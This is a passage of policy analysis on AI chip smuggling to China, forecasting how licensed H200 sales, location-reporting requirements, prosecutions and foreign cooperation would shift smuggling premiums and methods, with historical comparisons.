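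Lawful sales should limit what smugglers can charge for some chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), Nvidia can apply to sell the H200 to China, with a 25% duty. If Beijing lets those chips in freely and the licensed quantity is large, few buyers would pay a smuggler more than about 25% extra for an H200, even if Nvidia passed on the whole duty. The premium on Blackwells should fall much less, because the H200 is a weaker substitute for them. If the H200 premium stayed at 50% while licensed chips were easy to buy, those paying it would probably be buyers who could not get a licence, such as military institutes.

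In April 2026, Kozlowskyj wrote in *AI Chip Smuggling* that more federal prosecutions were very likely within a year, and new charges followed in October and December. She also expected smugglers to move to new jurisdictions and to ship components instead of finished servers. If they ship components, loose chips and circuit boards would make up a growing share of the goods in court papers and customs seizures. Both changes would fit the 1807 record, in which the Laffites changed their base and their method of sale, and shipping components would weaken every check designed to find servers.

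If Congress requires chips to report their location and BIS insists on signals instead of occasional audits, large schemes that buy from the same supplier for years should become rarer, and small one-off buyers should make up more of the new cases. If another scheme on the scale of Company-1 ran for two years with location checks in force, the checks would not be working.

Foreign cooperation may instead decline under U.S. pressure. In the early 1980s President Reagan tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Several allied governments ordered their companies not to comply, and he backed down. BIS has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. If it imposes them on Malaysia or Thailand, the Cold War record suggests that those governments will allow fewer inspections, which would show up in BIS's count of end-use checks.

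The comparison with Brazil also suggests that if Chinese customs officers begin seizing restricted chips in large numbers, the premium on smuggled chips should rise and the quantity smuggled should fall within months, even if Washington changes nothing. If a similar drop followed a new American rule alone, while Beijing still allowed resale, the destination government would matter less than Brazil's experience implies.
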